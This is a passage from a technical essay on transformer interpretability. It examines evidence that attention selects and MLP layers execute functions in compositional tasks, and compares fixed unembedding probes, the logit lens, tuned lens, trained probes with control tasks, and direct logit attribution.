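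They trained a model on 100 in-order compositions and tested it on prompts in which some functions came from another slot's set. Accuracy was 100% with every function in its usual slot, but fell to between 11% and 13% with one function out of place, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A single failed step is enough to cause this drop, because every later step starts from its wrong result and they measured accuracy on the final six tokens.

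The model therefore learned something like "this function in this slot", which is narrower than a lookup that works wherever the task token appears. The token embeddings suggest one possible reason. As in the hand-built model, the embeddings of task tokens were roughly at right angles to those of data tokens, but the embeddings of functions from the same slot were also related to one another. This grouping appeared only when the training data were limited to in-order compositions. Attention may have learned to select tokens by the features that a slot's functions share, in which case it would miss a function from another slot. Or attention may find the right slot, and the MLP layer may fail because it has never received that function together with that position. Measuring the probe's accuracy on displaced functions could help to separate these explanations, but Ramesh and colleagues averaged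 their probe accuracies over in-order compositions only.

More varied training data reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Training on 21 single-function sequences, 10 in-order compositions and 100 out-of-order ones gave 74% accuracy when all five functions were in their usual slots and 48% when none were.

### How strongly the experiments support the conclusion

Ramesh and colleagues word their conclusion more cautiously in some versions of the paper than in others. In the abstracts of the preprint and the ICML paper, they state as fact that attention layers select a capability and feed-forward layers execute it. On the conference proceedings' website, they write that the attention layers "seem to select" the capability. They are also cautious in the paper's introduction, where they write that the probe and the attention maps suggest this mechanism.

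The cautious version fits the evidence better, because Ramesh and colleagues report no intervention on the trained models, such as replacing an attention layer's output and checking whether the model then applies a different function. Their evidence consists of readings from an undisturbed model, a construction showing that the mechanism is possible, and comparisons between architectures.

In one of these comparisons, Ramesh and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older type of network that processes tokens one at a time and has no attention. With 50 compositions in the step-by-step format, several LSTMs reached 99% or more on the compositions in their training data, but none exceeded 29% on new ones. In a second test, they placed each task token directly before the results it applied to, so that the network didn't have to retain it for long. The best LSTM then reached 88.5%. The improvement suggests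 that much of the difficulty was in finding the right task token, which Ramesh and colleagues think attention does in Transformers. But LSTMs differ from Transformers in many other ways, and this comparison can't establish what the attention layers in a particular Transformer do.

### Fitting several steps into one pass

Ramesh and colleagues found that models trained in the direct format failed on new compositions of bijections, even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125. Their reported accuracies are close to what a model would score by memorising its training compositions and guessing on the rest. The last column below gives a simple estimate of that score, assuming guesses are right 10% of the time.

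| Compositions in the training data | Share of all 3,125 | Reported accuracy | Memorising and guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| 500 | 16% | 21% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 38% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 64% | 66% | 68% |

In the step-by-step format, the same 100 compositions were enough for 100% accuracy. This difference is why the probing experiment used that format. Probing a model that has memorised whole compositions wouldn't show where it applies each function.

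Ramesh and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the order of the layers. To apply F and then G in one pass, the model needs G in a later layer than F. A model that can also apply G and then F may have to learn a copy of each function at several depths.

Ramesh and colleagues estimate how many compositions the model needs in training, using a simplified model based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to see every item in a set at least once. In the step-by-step format, a composition of L functions provides L useful examples, because the model can learn each function once and reuse it. In the direct format, each layer has to learn the functions separately, so the model needs about L times as many compositions. For 21 functions drawn freely in five slots, the estimate is roughly 15 compositions for the step-by-step format and 77 for the direct format.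 This can't explain the failure after 2,000 compositions, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to gradient descent settling on weights that memorise, even though suitable weights exist.

The direct format did work for one combination of two functions, a bijection and a permutation that reorders the six tokens. Training on 250 of the 625 possible pairs gave 99%. Ramesh and colleagues speculate that this combination is easier because a bijection changes what the tokens are and a permutation changes where they are. The two operations don't interfere, so either can come first.

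They also conjecture that a Transformer of reasonable width needs a number of layers proportional to L for the direct format. A theorem in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) supports part of this. The task is to compute h(g(x)) from a prompt that lists the values of two functions, g and h, followed by an input x. A one-layer Transformer can't do this unless its size grows at least as fast as some power of the number of possible inputs.

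*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) gives a construction for composing k functions in one pass. Each layer attends twice as many functions ahead as the layer before, so the number of layers grows with the logarithm of k, much more slowly than Ramesh and colleagues conjectured. The tasks differ, however, because the prompt in this construction contains a token for every input of every function, together with its output, and attention can follow these tokens like pointers.

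The construction also shows that attention can apply a function stored in the weights, provided the prompt contains a token for each possible result. Besides the functions listed in the prompt, the construction uses hidden permutations, which the first layer stores in its query and key weights. Attention applies a hidden permutation by attending from each input's token to the token for the permuted input. Ramesh and colleagues' prompts don't guarantee such a token, because their six data tokens are random and may not include the correct answer.

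### Later studies of the same division of labour

The closest later test is in *Assign and Add* by Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), who cite Ramesh and colleagues. They trained a two-layer Transformer on prompts such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?", where the model has to find the number assigned to a variable and then add modulo 59. It scored over 98% on every type of problem, and 99.4% on test pairs of numbers missing from the training data.

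The attention weights showed how the model finds the numbers to add. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable before it, and the equals sign attends to the two terms of the sum. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the two assigned numbers. The vector entering the last MLP layer was almost exactly parallel to the sum of what the second attention layer copies from those numbers.

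Exoo and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the model's output. The probes failed before the last MLP layer and succeeded after it. We would expect this from the argument about sums, because adding a fixed number modulo 59 is a bijection, and different numbers give different bijections. A fixed probe could also fail before that layer if the answer were already there in a direction that the unembedding matrix doesn't use, but the failure of the trained probes rules this out.

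They also used the unembedding matrix, but applied it to an isolated part of the model instead of the running residual stream. For every pair of numbers, they calculated what the second attention layer would copy from each, fed the sum to the last MLP layer, and multiplied the result by the unembedding matrix. This part alone was correct for all but two of the 59² = 3,481 pairs (99.94%). The result is stronger than a jump in probe accuracy because it shows that these components can do the addition without the rest of the network.

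Two features of the design limit how far the result extends. Exoo and colleagues removed the MLP layer from the first block after finding that the task didn't need it, so the model couldn't split the addition between two MLP layers as a deeper model might. The task also has only one operation, so while attention selects the numbers, the experiment doesn't test the claim that it selects a function.

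Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, left parts of the Transformer at their random starting values and trained the rest. In one variant they froze the MLP layers, in another the query and key weights, and in a third they replaced the attention weights with a fixed random pattern that ignores the input. In the retrieval task, the model sees up to 30 pairs of keys and values, then has to give the value of one key. In the k-hop task, it repeatedly finds the last occurrence of a token and moves to the token that followed it. In the memorisation task, it has to store 262,144 random pairs in its weights.

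| Model | Retrieval | k-hop | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 100% | 99.99% | 100% |
| MLP layers frozen | 100% | 99.89% | 19% |
| Query and key weights frozen | 97.01% | 96.73% | 69% |
| Fixed random attention pattern | 11.24% | 48.58% | 67% |

When the answer is in the prompt, attention can find it with almost no help from trained MLP layers, but the attention weights must depend on the input. When the answer has to come from the model's own parameters, training the MLP layers matters most. A model has to store Ramesh and colleagues' lookup tables in its parameters, so these results fit their conclusion. But freezing the query and key weights also reduced memorisation, and Dong and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of layer collaborate. The experiment also used restricted models, and an unrestricted one may divide the computation between attention and MLP layers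 differently.

Even with the fixed random attention pattern, models reached 100% on modular addition. The two numbers are always in the same places, so attention doesn't have to choose between positions based on their content. A task can therefore appear to test selection while requiring very little of it.

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes a way to test where a trained model stores what it has learned. The method trains a one-layer Transformer on one set of sequences, then on a second set until it forgets the first. It then combines the attention weights from after the switch to the second set with the MLP weights saved before it. If the MLP layer stores the sequences, this hybrid should recall the first set better than chance. The test would also suit Ramesh and colleagues' task. Two models could learn different lookup tables for the same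 task tokens, and a researcher could swap their MLP layers to see which model's tables each hybrid uses.

When the prompt contains the functions, researchers have looked for the mechanism in attention. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) studies a small Transformer, with two encoder layers and two decoder layers, that learns to expand symbolic expressions into sequences of colours. It traces the algorithm through attention heads that work together.

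Ramesh and colleagues' task also makes it easy to select the right functions, because each one is named by its own token. In *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?* (2024), Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues studied models that had to infer the task from the context. These models did poorly on new combinations of familiar components, even though their architecture was expressive enough to handle them. They succeeded only when the researchers added a bottleneck that separated inferring the task from carrying it out.

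## How does this differ from the logit lens?

Researchers had been applying the unembedding matrix to the middle vectors of language models for several years before Ramesh and colleagues used it as a fixed probe. They call this the logit lens, after the blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020) by a writer known as nostalgebraist. Both methods compute the same matrix product, but the logit lens usually displays the top tokens for a single text, whereas the fixed probe counts correct answers over a dataset.

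### The original readings of GPT-2

In the post, nostalgebraist examined GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Its largest version has 48 blocks, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and it uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute output logits. After each block, nostalgebraist normalised the vector (without the learned scale and bias) and multiplied it by that matrix. The result is a grid with a row for each block and a column for each position in the text. Each cell shows the token with the highest logit.

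One of the texts was the abstract of the paper on GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early reading gave "oreceptor", which later blocks changed to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early reading gave "million". The model's final prediction was a comma, but the text continues with "billion".

According to nostalgebraist, the predictions usually began as nonsense in the earliest blocks, became shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then improved, although some texts skipped a stage. The probabilities often came close to their final values long before the last block.

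A network could rotate its vectors arbitrarily in every block and still compute the same output, and the lens would then return nonsense. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each block adds to its input, so keeping the same directions is easy to learn. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. For example, a single weight of 4 adds 16 to the penalty, while four weights of 1 add only 4. If the second reason is right, a deeper model should spread a lookup over more layers, which could explain the gradual curves that Ramesh and colleagues found in their deeper models.

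As in other tied models, the reading before the first block is mostly the input token. After a single block, the reading already resembled the final output more than the input, which was puzzling because the input token might be expected to fade slowly as the prediction takes over. Part of this jump came from the distance measure, whose result depends on the direction of comparison. Measured from the input instead, as readers of the post suggested, the jump was much smaller, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.

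The other puzzle was a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the lens's top prediction only in the very last layers, even though the model could have copied it from the earlier sentence. The model must have carried the word in a form that the lens didn't show. nostalgebraist chose the name "lens" partly because the method shows only some of what happens inside the model.

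Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) published a very similar technique in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* a few months before the logit lens post. BERT is a Transformer that learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. They applied its output stage, which has its own hidden layer, to the vectors from every layer. For most of the models they tested, the top token at the intermediate layers matched the input token at the same position more than 80% of the time. GPT-2 probably behaves differently because it is trained to output the next token, while BERT is trained to output the token at the current position.

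This measurement is closer in form to the fixed probe than the blog post's method is. It needs no training and measures accuracy on a dataset with known answers. But the answer was already in the input, so no layer had to compute it, and high accuracy means the layers kept the token readable. Kao and colleagues also inserted copies of existing layers without retraining. When they extended ALBERT-large to 50 layers this way, accuracy was still about 80%, which suggests that its layers use much the same directions.

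### One text or a whole dataset

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, write the lens as a function of any vector *x* with the same length as the residual stream:

lens(x) = softmax(W_U · LN(x))

LN is the final normalisation. The top token from this expression is the fixed probe's prediction if Ramesh and colleagues included the normalisation, which is uncertain. They apply the probe after every sublayer and score each prediction as right or wrong. The original lens reads once per block and compares each reading with the model's final prediction.

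The main advantage of the logit lens is that it also shows the wrong tokens. In the one-layer composition model, it would show which token ranks highest after attention, and therefore whether the MLP layer has to raise the answer above the current token, the task token or something else.

Wrong tokens can also reveal an intermediate step. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write words in a different script. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, pieces of the word in Latin letters ("ka", "adu", "va") appeared in the middle-to-upper layers before the Devanagari characters did. Wherever a Latin piece is the top token, accuracy against the Devanagari answer is zero, as it would be if the layer held no information about the word.

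The lens also needs no answer key, so it works on any text, but its readings can converge on a wrong prediction. In the "175" example, comparing each block with the model's final prediction would measure progress towards the comma, while the fixed probe would measure progress towards "billion".

A single text can't show how often a pattern occurs. nostalgebraist found that the rank of the input token developed very differently for three commas in the same passage. It is also easy to remember the texts whose readings make sense and overlook the others. Averaging over a dataset avoids both problems.

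Recent papers also often apply the logit lens to whole datasets. Gurgurov and colleagues, for example, counted how often the top token was in Latin script and had a probability above 0.1. *Reason to Rote* (2025) treats the lens's top token at the equals sign of an addition problem as each layer's predicted answer, which is the same method as the fixed probe.

### Reading a sublayer's output alone

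Researchers soon extended the lens to attention and MLP layers. In 2021, nostalgebraist published a notebook that explored their contributions within each block. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, read the residual stream before and after each MLP layer, which are the same two points per block that Ramesh and colleagues use. If *x* is the stream before the MLP layer and *o* is the layer's output, and normalisation is left aside, then

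W_U(x + o) = W_U x + W_U o

Unembedding the output alone therefore gives the change in the logits. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. It splits a token's final logit into one term for the embedding and one for each sublayer. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) divides the attention terms further, by head and by the position that the head read from. Unembedding the running sum can't separate the heads in a layer this way, because they work in parallel and there is no residual stream "after head 3" to read.

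The two kinds of reading can point to different layers as the most important. Suppose the correct answer is a, the other tokens are b and c, and a block changes the logits as follows.

| Reading | a | b | c | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before attention | 1 | 5 | 0 | b |
| Attention output alone | 3 | 0 | 0 | a |
| Stream after attention | 4 | 5 | 0 | b |
| MLP output alone | 0 | −2 | 1 | c |
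| Stream after the MLP layer | 4 | 3 | 1 | a |

By direct logit attribution, attention adds 3 to the logit of a, and the MLP layer adds nothing. But the MLP layer lowers the logit of b, which makes a the top token. The running sum therefore changes from wrong to right at the MLP layer, and the fixed probe attributes the entire gain in accuracy to that layer, although its output doesn't favour a when read alone.

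Attribution to the difference between a and b includes this effect, which attribution to the correct token's logit misses. By this measure, attention contributes 3 and the MLP layer 2, so attention still ranks first. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the layer that writes an answer into the stream from the layer where the answer becomes visible.

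Both readings leave out what a layer contributes through later layers, which is why the attribution is called "direct". In the hand-built model, both would attribute the answer to the MLP layer alone, even though the model also needs attention to select the function.

For example, Katz and Belinkov gave GPT-2 small the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Read alone, the output of the attention layer in block 10 had "John" as its top token, with "Mary" second at about 2%. After that output was added to the stream, "Mary" had almost 93%. Because logits add, an output that favours "John" over "Mary" must have reduced Mary's lead, leaving aside the constant from the normalisation's bias. "Mary" was therefore already ahead in the stream, and the graph in *VISIT* also has "Mary" as the top token at the layer's normalised input. The layer could still have made "Mary"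 more probable by lowering other tokens, but we would need the probability just before the addition to find out.

Sublayer outputs are also harder to interpret than the stream. Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for shared concepts among the 30 highest-scoring tokens of MLP outputs. In GPT-2, the students could assign 46% of the tokens to a concept, but most of these were common function words or punctuation, and without them the share was 11.8%. Nina, by contrast, found the outputs of attention and MLP layers in Llama-2-7B interpretable. The two studies used different models and different standards, as Nina judged a handful of prompts by eye. An interpretable output also may not affect the prediction, as in her pineapple example.

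The unembedding matrix can't decode every vector inside a sublayer. When Katz and Belinkov applied it directly to the outputs of individual attention heads in GPT-2 medium, the top 50 tokens bore no relation to those of the whole attention layer. They found a relation only after multiplying the head outputs by the layer's output matrix, which maps them into the residual stream.

### When an attribution is misleading

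Van Duijn and colleagues write direct logit attribution for a single layer as the layer's output, normalised and then unembedded. Normalising each output separately removes its size, so a vector and ten times that vector give the same result. A layer that adds almost nothing can then score as highly as one that decides the answer, and the contributions no longer add up to the final logits. Using the same scale factor for every layer's output, as TransformerLens does, avoids both problems.

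The size of an attention or MLP update doesn't show how much it changes the correct token's margin over its rival. A large update leaves the margin unchanged if it raises both tokens' logits equally. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the logit lens to compute this margin at every layer, but then explains the margin's growth by comparing the sizes of the attention and MLP updates.

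Later layers can also delete what an earlier one wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a language model with four blocks. They measured how much of a first-block attention head's output remained in the residual stream at each later point. Almost all of it remained through the second block. In the third, six of the eight attention heads removed about 90% of it by writing roughly the opposite vector. When they kept these heads from receiving the first head's output in their values, 91% remained after the third attention layer, compared with 12% normally.

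They then looked for prompts on which direct logit attribution would wrongly credit the first head. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, the head increased the logit of "bottom" relative to "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its attributed contribution hardly changed. The head promoted "bottom" regardless of its input, and the later heads cancelled most of this effect. The same replacement had a large effect on other heads with high attributions.

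A running sum includes both the writing and the later deletion, so the two largely cancel by the final layer. Readings taken between the two still contain the temporary push. Averaging over inputs helps if the correct answer varies, because a constant push towards one token makes some answers look better and others worse. The correct answer does vary in Ramesh and colleagues' experiment. Janiak and colleagues recommend varying it and combining attribution with activation patching.

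### Is a fixed matrix a probe?

Ramesh and colleagues call their measurement a linear probe and say they follow Geva and colleagues in fixing its parameters to the unembedding layer. Other researchers disagree on whether "probe" implies training. Kao and colleagues call their method "probing by output layer", but note that a typical probe is a classifier that needs training data. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) defines probing as training a classifier and treats the logit lens as separate. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) instead lists the logit lens under linear probes.

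A fixed probe can miss answers that a trained one would find. A reader who assumes that "linear probe accuracy" in Ramesh and colleagues' paper refers to a trained probe will therefore take the flat readings after attention as stronger evidence than they are that the answer is absent there.

The definition of the logit lens has hardly changed since 2020, but researchers now add more caveats. Van Duijn and colleagues give the same formula as Katz and Belinkov and call the result the model's tentative prediction. They consider the lens highly informative in the last third of a network but often meaningless in early layers, a weakness the tuned lens is meant to correct. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) also warns that the logit lens can underestimate the information in early layers.

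Even so, van Duijn and colleagues suggest that if "Paris" jumps from rank 100 to rank 1 at layer 14, the attention heads or MLP in that layer retrieved the fact. Like Ramesh and colleagues, they infer that a layer computed the answer because the answer becomes readable there. This conflicts with the warning about early layers, since one of them could have retrieved "Paris" in a form that the lens can't read.

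Gurgurov and colleagues used the lens to form a hypothesis, then tested it causally with activation patching. Replacing the activations of five late attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B throughout generation switched the output from Latin script to Devanagari in every test case. They patched only attention heads and left open whether MLP layers compute the signals these heads read.

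## What changes when the probe is trained instead of fixed?

If a researcher suspects that a layer holds the answer in a form the fixed probe misses, they can train a probe on that layer's vectors. The more of the probe's parameters they train, the more forms it can detect. But a probe with enough trainable parameters can also compute the answer itself from information the model has not yet combined.

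### How much each readout learns

For a vector *h* at some layer, three common readouts score the possible answers as follows:

Fixed probe: W_U · LN(h)

Tuned lens: W_U · LN(Ah + b)

Linear classifier: Wh + c

The fixed probe has no parameters of its own to train. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens keeps the model's normalisation and unembedding matrix but first applies a learned affine map, which consists of a matrix A and a constant vector b. Alain and Bengio's linear classifier replaces the unembedding matrix with its own learned matrix W and constant vector c. Learned readouts usually have separate weights for each layer. The table gives the number of weights for the largest GPT-2 (vectors of 1,600 numbers, 50,257 tokens) and for Ramesh and colleagues' main model (vectors of 120 numbers, about 35 tokens).

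| Readout | Fitted numbers per layer, GPT-2 | Fitted numbers per layer, composition model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed probe plus a learned constant b | 1,600 | 120 |
| Tuned lens | 2,561,600 | 14,520 |
| Linear classifier, one class per token | 80,461,457 | 4,235 |
| Linear classifier, ten classes | 16,010 | 1,210 |

For GPT-2, the tuned lens is about 31 times smaller than a classifier over the whole vocabulary. Belrose and colleagues found that learning a new unembedding matrix for each layer took considerably more training and often gave worse predictions.

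In the composition model the order is reversed, because the vocabulary has fewer tokens than the vector has dimensions. If the rows of W_U are linearly independent, the tuned lens can reproduce the ranking of any linear classifier over the 35 tokens, given the right matrix A and vector b. It then has as much freedom as the classifier, and the two differ only in their training targets. A linear classifier usually learns to predict the correct labels, while the tuned lens learns to match the probabilities the model outputs after its last layer, even when the model is wrong.

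*Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar method at about the same time. It uses a linear map to approximate the final vector from a middle one, then passes the result to the model's output stage. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) makes such a map much smaller by passing the vector through a bottleneck 1% as wide. For the largest GPT-2, the bottleneck would have 16 dimensions and the map 51,200 numbers.

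### Why researchers added a learned map

The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but failed on several later model families. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token. nostalgebraist had tried to repair the lens for GPT-Neo by running the last block before unembedding, but this helped only partly.

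Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens was biased towards certain tokens regardless of the text. They averaged its probabilities over many texts and compared the result with the average of the model's final probabilities. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average final probabilities of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

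A bias like this could hide an answer from the fixed probe. Suppose a middle layer of the composition model ranks the ten data tokens correctly, except that one of them always gets a large bonus. The probe would return that token every time and be right in about 10% of cases, the same as if the layer held no information about the answer. Fitting only the constant b would correct the bias. This would be safe because b is the same for every input and so can't contain a lookup table.

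The full tuned lens also corrects for directions that change from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues started each map at the identity, where it is equal to the logit lens, and then trained it on about 66 million tokens. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and had much less bias. A map trained for one layer also worked nearly as well on nearby layers, which suggests that the form of the vectors changes gradually.

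"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tests whether the tuned lens relies on the same directions as the model. Removing the directions with the most influence on the lens tended to change the model's own output disproportionately. This is evidence that the lens doesn't depend mainly on information that the model ignores.

These failures show that the logit lens can work on one model family and fail on another. All the models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't show how it performs on current models.

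### When the readout does the lookup itself

The hand-built one-layer Transformer clearly shows the main risk of training. Its task has six cases, one for each combination of a data token (a, b or c) and a function (F₁ or F₂). F₁ sends a to b, b to c and c to a, while F₂ swaps a and b and leaves c unchanged. Suppose a researcher fits a linear classifier to all six cases at each reading and finds the best possible weights.

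| Reading | Fixed probe | Best linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Before attention | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| After attention | At most 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| After the MLP layer | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Before attention, the vector contains only the data token. The classifier can learn to answer b for a, which is right under both functions, and to give answers for b and c that are each right under one function. It gets four cases right before any layer has run, so that score comes entirely from the lookup table in its weights. If every prompt used F₁, the classifier would be right every time.

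After attention, the vector also contains the task token, and the classifier gets one more case right. It can't get all six right, because a sum of separate contributions from the data token and the task token can't represent two different bijections. The extra case shows that attention has brought in useful information, which the fixed probe misses.

Training a readout on the model's own outputs, as with the tuned lens, only partly removes the risk. Belrose and colleagues argue that this training doesn't reward the readout for learning more than the model has learned. But what the model has learned includes what its later layers do. If the layers after the one being read apply F₁ to every prompt, the final output contains the result of F₁, and a tuned lens could learn the lookup from it. The danger is smaller in a language model, where one map has to work for all kinds of text and can't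 easily specialise in one task. A composition model has only one task, so its tuned lens would be trained on exactly the prompts the researcher wants to study.

Yom Din and colleagues conclude from their linear maps that GPT-2 and BERT often predict the final output in early layers. But the maps may be doing some of the computation that the model itself does only in later layers. The result is strong evidence that an approximately linear step leads from the early vector to the output, but weaker evidence that the model has already computed the output by that layer.

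### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure how much of a trained probe's accuracy the probe could achieve by memorising. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs, and fitted probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define

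selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good on the real task but differ greatly in their capacity to memorise. When predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the probe with 1,000 hidden units scored slightly higher on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%). Dropout, then the most common way to restrain probes, didn't reliably help, but making the hidden layer much smaller did.

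Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy was higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read from it. A trained probe's accuracy can therefore peak at a layer where memorising is easiest.

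Ramesh and colleagues' bijections are unusual because each one is itself an arbitrary table from tokens to tokens, like a control task. A trained probe on the input vector would reach 100% accuracy on both a single bijection and an invented one, so its selectivity would be zero. That would be the correct result, since no layer has run yet. The fixed probe needs no control task because it has no weights to fit, so its average accuracy over randomly drawn answer tables is always 10%.

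Barez and colleagues still recommend reading a probe's accuracy together with its selectivity, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task can be too easy to be a fair comparison. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The likely reason is that the model's vectors already encode which word is present, so a high control score can reflect the vectors as well as the probe.

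Researchers can also test a trained probe on combinations absent from its training data. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) fitted linear probes to language models that were solving small systems of equations, such as "A=1+B, B=2+3, C=4+5; A=?". The probes had to output one of ten digits. No combination such as 1+2 appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising that 1+2 is 3.

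Their problems also contained a built-in control. C is irrelevant to the question, so the model has no need to calculate it. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes for A and B reached 100% while the model wrote out its solution, but probes for C never exceeded 44% at any position or layer. If the probes had been doing the additions themselves, they might have been expected to find C as well. (The model may also have failed to bring the two digits of C together at one position, in which case no probe could have added them.)

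### Corrections that use the model's own later layers

It is possible to correct for a change of form without fitting anything. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, which has the same shape as a tuned lens without the constant:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · LN(Jh))

The matrix J comes from the model itself. A small change to a middle vector passes through the remaining layers and changes the final vectors at that position and all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects for very small changes. Averaging it over positions and 1,000 prompts gives one J for each layer. Setting J to the identity gives the logit lens.

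The paper reports that the Jacobian lens finds meaningful words in layers where the logit lens shows nothing interpretable, although its readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the network. In one example, where Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and introspect, the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts" in the middle layers and switched to the predicted next token only in the last few. A fixed probe that tests for the next token would score zero on those middle readings, even though they contain information about the task.

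The Jacobian lens can't learn a task from labels, because J is computed without them. But it doesn't fully solve the problem of locating a computation, because J summarises what later layers do. If a later MLP layer usually turns a into b, then strengthening a in the middle of the network strengthens b at the end. J includes part of that conversion, so the lens may show some b at a layer that holds only a. This fits the lens's purpose of showing what a vector is disposed to make the model say, which is different from what the model has already computed.

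The coda lens runs a middle vector through a model's closing blocks before unembedding it, while the logit lens skips those blocks. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two lenses on Huginn-3.5B, which repeats four blocks (R1 to R4) many times and then applies two closing blocks, called the coda. They used 100 arithmetic questions and checked whether the five top tokens could begin a number.

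The lenses gave opposite results. With the logit lens, many of the top tokens were numeric after R1, R2 and R3, but almost none were numeric after R4. With the coda lens, virtually none were numeric after R1 or R2, but nearly all were after R4. For one vector after R4, the logit lens gave "inc", "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave "6", "5" and "1".

A researcher using only the logit lens might have concluded that R4 erases the numbers. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 needs a different format because its output has to work for both the coda and R1 on the next repetition. The coda lens needs no extra training, but it adds two blocks of nonlinear computation, so the coda could have computed part of a correct reading. The experiment shows that a lens that works at one layer can fail at the next, though readings may change more smoothly in most Transformers, which don't repeat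 blocks.

### Where trained and fixed readings disagree

In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) applied a trained probe and the logit lens to the same vectors. He wrote 300 questions on finance, medicine and transport, each with a right and a wrong one-token answer, and added one of the two answers to each question. He then trained a linear probe at every layer to tell, from the vector at the answer's position, whether the answer was right. He used the logit lens on those vectors to compare the probabilities of the right and wrong tokens.

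Marín tested seven models but excluded Qwen2 1.5B, because its tokenizer split some answers into several tokens. The table gives depth as a percentage of the layers. Its last column shows the depth at which the right token's share under the logit lens was lowest when the input contained the wrong token.

| Model | Trained probe, peak accuracy | Depth of the peak | Accuracy at the last layer | Logit lens, depth of the lowest share |
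|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 85% | 35% | 76% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 47% | 75% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78% | 45% | 71% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78% | 52% | 67% | 100% |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 79% | 21% | 72% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 74% | 41% | 62% | 87% |

In all six models, the trained probe's accuracy peaked between 21% and 52% of the way through the model, while the logit lens reached its extreme at 85% or later. The trained probe also became less accurate towards the end, but in Alain and Bengio's image classifiers, accuracy rose all the way to the output. This difference makes sense, because an image classifier has to output the label that the probe is trained to predict, while a language model doesn't have to output whether the preceding answer was right.

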